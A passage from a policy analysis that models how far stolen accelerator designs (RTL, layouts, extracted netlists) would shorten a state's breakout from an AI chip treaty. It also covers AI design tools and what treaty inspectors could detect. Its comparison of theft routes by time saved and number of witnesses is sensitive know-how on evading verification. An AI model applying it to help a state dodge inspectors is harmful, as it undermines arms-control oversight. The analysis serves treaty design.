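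Most other estimates are longer, and they cover different parts of the work. *The Deep Learning Revolution and Its Implications for Computer Architecture* (2019) says many projects take 18 to 24 months from the start until the chips are running in a data centre. AMD said in 2024 that companies had cut the design cycle for AI chips from 18–24 months to 12. Futurum's *Jalapeño in Nine Months*, an analyst's article, says 18 to 24 months from concept to tape-out is still fast for a leading accelerator. *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) says a new chip takes 18 to 36 months and more than $400 million, with teams of hundreds who typically start from an existing design.

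All of these figures come from people with something to promote. Companies publicise their quick projects, and Krishna and colleagues, who developed an AI system for designing chips, benefit if the ordinary method looks slow. But delays are common. *Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026) cites a 2024 industry survey in which 75% of chip projects were behind schedule.

Among recent projects, Jalapeño, an accelerator for running language models, has the best-documented dates. OpenAI (2026) announced that it and Broadcom had taken the chip from initial design to tape-out in nine months. ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) counts the nine months from the first RTL. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, count from when the team was hired and get about 16 months. The table uses their dates, adds OpenAI's planned first deployment, and places the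 first RTL nine months before tape-out.

| Date | Step | Months since hiring began |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | OpenAI starts to hire the team | 0 |
| About February 2025 | Engineers write the first RTL | 7 |
| November 2025 | Tape-out | 16 |
| About May 2026 | Engineers start testing finished chips | 22 |
| August 2026 | A revised version is in the factory | 25 |
| End of 2026 | Planned first deployment | 29 |
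| 2027 | Production grows, mostly late in the year | 30–41 |

Nearly half of the 29 months come after tape-out, even though OpenAI could use TSMC's factories and buy the newest memory. The nine months cited in headlines are less than a third of the total.

### A model of the time saved

A simple formula shows how design time and factory time combine:

T = max(F, D) + S

Here F is the month the factory is ready, D is the month of tape-out, and S is the number of months needed to make the first chips and correct their faults. T is the month the state has a working chip ready for volume production. T excludes the time needed to make tens of thousands of chips, which is about the same however the state got its design.

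The estimates below allow four months for architecture, 12 for RTL and design verification, six for physical design (turning the RTL into a layout) and eight for first silicon and correction. These are round numbers, because no published schedule separates all four stages. But the 22 months to tape-out fit the published ranges, and the 30-month total is close to Jalapeño's 29.

A state could start with more than a blank page:

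- Architecture papers like Ding's might cut the architecture stage from four months to one, since the engineers would still have to write all the RTL.
- Stolen RTL and tests would leave about five months of work to replace missing blocks, such as the memory interface, and test the result. Physical design would take another six.
- A usable layout for the same process would need about a month of checks and mask preparation.
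- A netlist recovered from a bought chip has no names or tests, so engineers might need eight months to understand and repair it, then six for physical design. If the laboratory began extracting it only at the start of breakout, that might add a year, which is generous given the error rates in published work.

| Starting point | Tape-out (month) | Total if the factory is ready at month 6 | Total if it is ready at month 18 |
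|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 22 | 30 | 30 |
| Architecture papers | 19 | 27 | 27 |
| Bought chip, extraction starts at breakout | 26 | 34 | 34 |
| Netlist extracted before breakout | 14 | 22 | 26 |
| Stolen RTL and tests | 11 | 19 | 26 |
| Usable layout for the same process | 1 | 14 | 26 |

If the factory is ready early, stolen RTL saves 11 months and a stolen, usable layout saves 16. If the factory isn't ready until month 18, each saves only four months, because both teams have to wait for it before they can make chips. The team with stolen RTL finishes its layout in month 11 and waits seven months, while the team with the stolen layout waits 17.

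The time saved is max(F, D from scratch) minus max(F, D with the stolen files), where F is the time until the factory is ready and D is the time until the design is ready. A stolen layout saves more time than stolen RTL only if the factory is ready before month 11. If the factory is ready in month 22 or later, no stolen design saves any time.

When the factory opens late, even architecture papers save three months, almost as much as a complete layout, because a small head start is enough to bring tape-out close to the opening date.

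Reverse-engineering a purchased accelerator takes longer than designing a new one unless the laboratory can extract the netlist within about eight months or has already extracted it. A stolen layout for the wrong manufacturing process saves roughly as much time as a netlist extracted in advance, because software can extract the circuit from the layout without a microscope.

A better theft could still help in one way when the factory is late, since a proven layout might need fewer corrections than a refitted design. If it cut the correction stage from eight months to five, the total would fall from 26 months to 23. Hygon's experience suggests caution about such estimates. The formula gives nine months for a state that has both a usable layout and a ready factory on the first day, but Hygon took about a year to reach production after AMD's required involvement ended, even with a matching foundry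 and AMD's engineers available.

### Changing the assumptions

The time saved depends heavily on how fast the designers work. The next table compares a fast team that takes 16 months to reach tape-out, as with Jalapeño, with a slow one that takes 36, the top of the range that Krishna and colleagues give. It assumes that stolen RTL halves the time to tape-out in every case.

| Team | Tape-out from scratch (month) | Saved by RTL, factory at month 6 | Saved by layout, factory at month 6 | Saved by either, factory at month 18 |
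|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 16 | 8 months | 10 months | nothing |
| Medium | 22 | 11 months | 16 months | 4 months |
| Slow | 36 | 18 months | 30 months | 18 months |

A slow team could save the most time by using a stolen design, but a team that needs 36 months to design its own chip may also be unable to work out why a stolen one fails.

Losing access to design software could also slow down a capable team. Aarne, a researcher on compute governance, writes that the United States has used its dominance of chip-design software to hold back other countries' chip industries for thirty years. Chinese designers still depend heavily on programs from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens. If other members of an agreement cut off licences for these programs, the loss would hamper original design most, adapting stolen RTL less, and making chips from an unchanged layout least.

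Changing the last stage has less effect. At Jalapeño's pace, first silicon and correction would take 13 months instead of eight, which would add five months to every total but not change the time saved.

The factory date of month 6 is the assumption most likely to be wrong, and it is probably too early for a state that has to build a factory. Jinhua was still months from full production 33 months after its negotiations with UMC began, and CXMT took far longer. SMIC was much quicker, but with a much older process. Month 6 is realistic only for a state that already has a suitable factory and needs to adjust it.

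F also includes high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, so the state has to wait for whichever is ready last, which for many states would be the memory.

### Research on what espionage is worth

All these savings depend on engineers being able to use stolen designs. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) concludes that imitating advanced weapons no longer saves time or money. It compares Imperial Germany, which built a battleship that rivalled Britain's Dreadnought, with China, which has struggled to bring its fighter aircraft up to American standards, and attributes the difference to an exponential growth in complexity. Gady (2019), introducing an interview with Gilli and Gilli, makes the milder claim that complexity has greatly reduced the advantage that espionage gives.

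The milder version of Gilli and Gilli's argument is easier to accept, because two cases can't show that imitation never saves time. Imperial Germany and modern China differ in much besides the complexity of what they tried to copy. A fighter's performance also depends on materials, engines and thousands of parts that must work together, and drawings capture only some of that. The digital part of an accelerator's design, by contrast, is a complete description that software can simulate and a suitable factory can build from. The argument therefore applies more strongly to the factory, and to the analogue circuits tuned to it, than to stolen RTL.

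*Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) found large productivity gains from the information that East German informants in the West supplied from 1970 to 1989. The study compared East German industries with their West German counterparts on total factor productivity, which is the output an industry gets from a given amount of labour and capital. It estimated that without the spying, the ratio of East German to West German productivity would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. For example, a ratio of 50% would have been about 43%.

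ITIF (2020), an American think tank, reports that a 2017 version of the study found espionage raised productivity by 41% in electronics, compared with 10.3% overall. The same version put the return at more than 500 to one, on a programme that cost €11 million.

These are productivity gains over two decades, so they can't be converted into months saved on one chip. Most of the benefit came from a few high-quality pieces of information, which fits the model's large difference between a finished layout and a collection of architecture papers. Industries closer to West Germany's technological frontier also gained more, presumably because their engineers could understand what they received. This is a problem for a state planning a breakout, because engineers skilled enough to make the best use of a stolen accelerator design also have the least need for it.

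### States that already have designers

A state that already makes an accelerator at home has finished designing and correcting it. If its new production lines match the old ones, the chip is ready as soon as the factory is. With a factory ready at month 6, the state's own chip would be ready eight months before one made from a stolen layout.

A stolen design would save China, for example, little or no time in reaching a first useful chip, because Chinese companies already design their own. According to a report reposted by The Republic of Agora (2025), Huawei may be able to design highly advanced chips but seems severely constrained in making them at scale. Hygon also sells accelerators. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, notes that Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips but that China has an emerging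 supply chain with some notable chips of its own.

A stolen architecture might still make later chips better. If it did 30% more work on the same amount of silicon, the state would need 23% fewer chips for the same total computing power, so a year of production would shrink to a little over nine months. The state could start making its own accelerator immediately and switch to the stolen architecture later.

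Stolen designs would most help the very few states that have a modern chip factory but no accelerator of their own. Taiwan and South Korea come closest, because their foundries make accelerators for foreign customers, but neither would have to steal anything. A government that seized TSMC's store of layouts and masks could keep the production lines running until memory or other supplies ran short, which would be far quicker than any theft in the model.

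A state with some competent designers could also design a simpler chip. Google's first TPU took 15 months from start to deployment, about as long as the 14 months for a stolen layout with an early factory. A similarly basic chip would be much less useful for training large models, but it might be good enough for a military that mainly wanted to run them.

### Stealing or designing before breakout

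The model measures all times from the decision to break out. A state can steal files years earlier, adapt them to its own factory and keep a finished layout ready, and none of that work would count as breakout time. If it could also make a small batch of test chips under some pretext, it could finish correcting the design before breakout.

But the same state could use those years to design its own chip, unless the agreement banned design work. Whether it stole a design or made its own, it would have a finished layout after three years of preparation. Theft would require less money and fewer engineers, and it might let the state start preparing later, but it would not shorten the breakout. Theft matters most when a state suddenly decides to break out, or when hiring a large design team would attract attention.

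Old design files normally lose value because competitors release better chips. Under an agreement that froze accelerator development, they would lose value much more slowly, and a design stolen before the freeze could still be among the best available ten years later. An agreement that let monitored production continue, as the 2025 draft does, would not have this effect.

### Software and AI design tools

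The formula leaves out the time a faithful copy could save on software. Existing programs may run on the copy, as they did on Hygon's processor, so the makers of a copied accelerator could avoid many months of writing compilers and libraries.

AI is making that advantage smaller. Shan and colleagues report that the Jalapeño team started with no software for its chip. After about three months with real silicon, the team was running several large language models on it, including some from other companies. OpenAI's coding system wrote much of the low-level code with little human help, and throughput in some tests more than doubled in under two weeks. The team also had a simulator accurate to within 5%, so it could start work on the software before the chips arrived. OpenAI has some of the best AI models and engineers in the world, and a state in breakout might have neither. Even so, software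 no longer seems like a strong reason to copy a chip rather than design an original one.

The effect of AI on chip design itself is harder to measure. OpenAI credits its nine-month design time partly to its own models, but also to Broadcom's experience in turning designs into silicon. In Briefly's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI's tech found chip optimizations*, OpenAI's president describes improvements that would have taken human designers weeks to find. Shan and colleagues report that AI assistance made one kind of arithmetic circuit 8% smaller and the matrix engine 10% smaller. These improvements make a better chip, but occasional savings of a few weeks would not cut a two-year project to nine months. Broadcom's experience probably explains more of the speed.

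Krishna and colleagues' system of AI agents took 80 hours to design, test and lay out a small accelerator block that compresses a language model's working memory and does part of its arithmetic. The block met its target speed in a layout for a reprogrammable chip. On a 16-nanometre process it would cover about 5.7 square millimetres, less than a hundredth of the area of an H100. Nobody manufactured the block, and the system was told to ignore error handling, which a commercial chip needs.

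Two of their other tests are closer to what a thief would need, because adapting stolen RTL involves both moving a design to a new manufacturing process and changing a design made by someone else. In the first test, the system designed an encryption circuit for a reprogrammable chip and then moved it to a 7-nanometre process (an academic model that no factory uses). The users warned it that part of the old circuit would be slow on the new process. It rebuilt that part and spread the work over 60 short steps, which let the circuit run at 3.2 gigahertz. In the second test, the system added a new function to someone else's open-source network switch. It needed much more detailed instructions than for a design of its own, but it didn't need help from the original engineers.

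Wang warns that writing RTL code faster doesn't necessarily mean delivering a chip faster. Changing one line of code can disturb the placement and timing of circuits across a chip, so engineers may have to repeat tests that the design had already passed. If an AI system misunderstands a requirement, it can make the same mistake in both the design and the test, so the faulty design passes. Synopsys has reported producing tested RTL up to 50 times faster, but Wang points out that such figures cover selected tasks and don't measure the time to deliver a chip.

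The formula shows how much this matters. If AI cut RTL and verification from 12 months to three and changed nothing else, a state designing from scratch would tape out at month 13 and finish at month 21 with an early factory. If AI instead halved all design work, including the adaptation of stolen files, the results would be:

| Starting point | Total without AI, factory at month 6 | Total if AI halves design work |
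|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 | 19 |
| Stolen RTL and tests | 19 | 14 |
| Usable layout for the same process | 14 | 14 |

With AI design tools, stolen RTL would save five months instead of 11, and a stolen layout would save no more time than RTL. The tools therefore make theft less valuable, although they may make a stolen netlist more useful by recovering a readable design from an otherwise unusable file. They also make breakout faster for everyone, including states that steal nothing, but they can't do much to shorten the months that wafers spend in the factory.

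### What treaty inspectors could see

Published work on AI treaties treats manufacturing as the main limit on new chips and says very little about design. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals. Six would track chip production and three would inspect factories, but none of the policy categories it compares covers chip design. The paper argues that a factory able to make frontier AI chips today would be too large and complex to keep secret. It adds that only a few companies make the necessary memory, packaging and lithography machines.

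The papers that discuss chip design focus on chips that a state has declared. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) considers how to check that AI chips have required design features, such as a unique identifier. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that inspectors might have to examine chip designs for hidden ways around the rules, then test a few randomly chosen chips against the approved design. Neither measure would find a stolen layout on an undeclared server.

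Concentrating on factories makes sense for states that have none, but less so for the 2025 draft treaty's main concern, a country that joins, builds up a chip industry under the agreement and then withdraws. Its factory would be ready on the day it left, so design would be the main limit on how soon it could produce a working chip. In the model, breakout would then take 30 months if the country designed the chip from scratch, 19 with stolen RTL and nine with a usable layout.

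Before tape-out, inspectors would have little to look at. A design team needs offices, computers and licensed software, and its work looks much like that of a company designing chips for cars or phones. An inspector could tell the difference by reading the RTL, but companies would strongly resist showing it. Even with access to the RTL, the inspector could recognise a theft only by comparing it with the victim's, which the victim would also want to keep secret.

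Secret chip design is easier to detect by finding the people involved than by finding the files. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes ways to detect secret AI projects that would also work against chip designers: interviews with researchers and people close to them, financial intelligence on hiring, asylum for whistleblowers and their families, and sting operations to catch experts willing to join. These methods would work best against an original design, which might need hundreds of engineers for nearly two years. Adapting stolen RTL would take fewer people and about half the time. If a stolen layout were usable, a small group could prepare it for manufacturing in a few weeks, so stealing one would save the most time and involve the fewest potential witnesses.

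Inspectors might detect a refitted design a little earlier than an unchanged layout. Its engineers need the factory's process design kit, and they would probably want to print a small test chip to check a new memory interface. The draft treaty lists large high-bandwidth memory among the features that identify today's AI chips, so a factory inspector should ask why anyone is testing such an interface.

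At tape-out, the design goes to a factory that inspectors may already be watching. The measures in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) include inspections to confirm that factories make only authorised designs. A mask set is also hard to overlook because it is so expensive. Krishna and colleagues put the cost of one for a 2-nanometre process at more than $30 million. If inspectors spotted the masks immediately, the state would still need about eight months to produce first silicon and correct the design, plus the time to make enough chips. If the inspectors had left because the treaty no longer applied, satellites could show that the factory was running but not which chip it was making.
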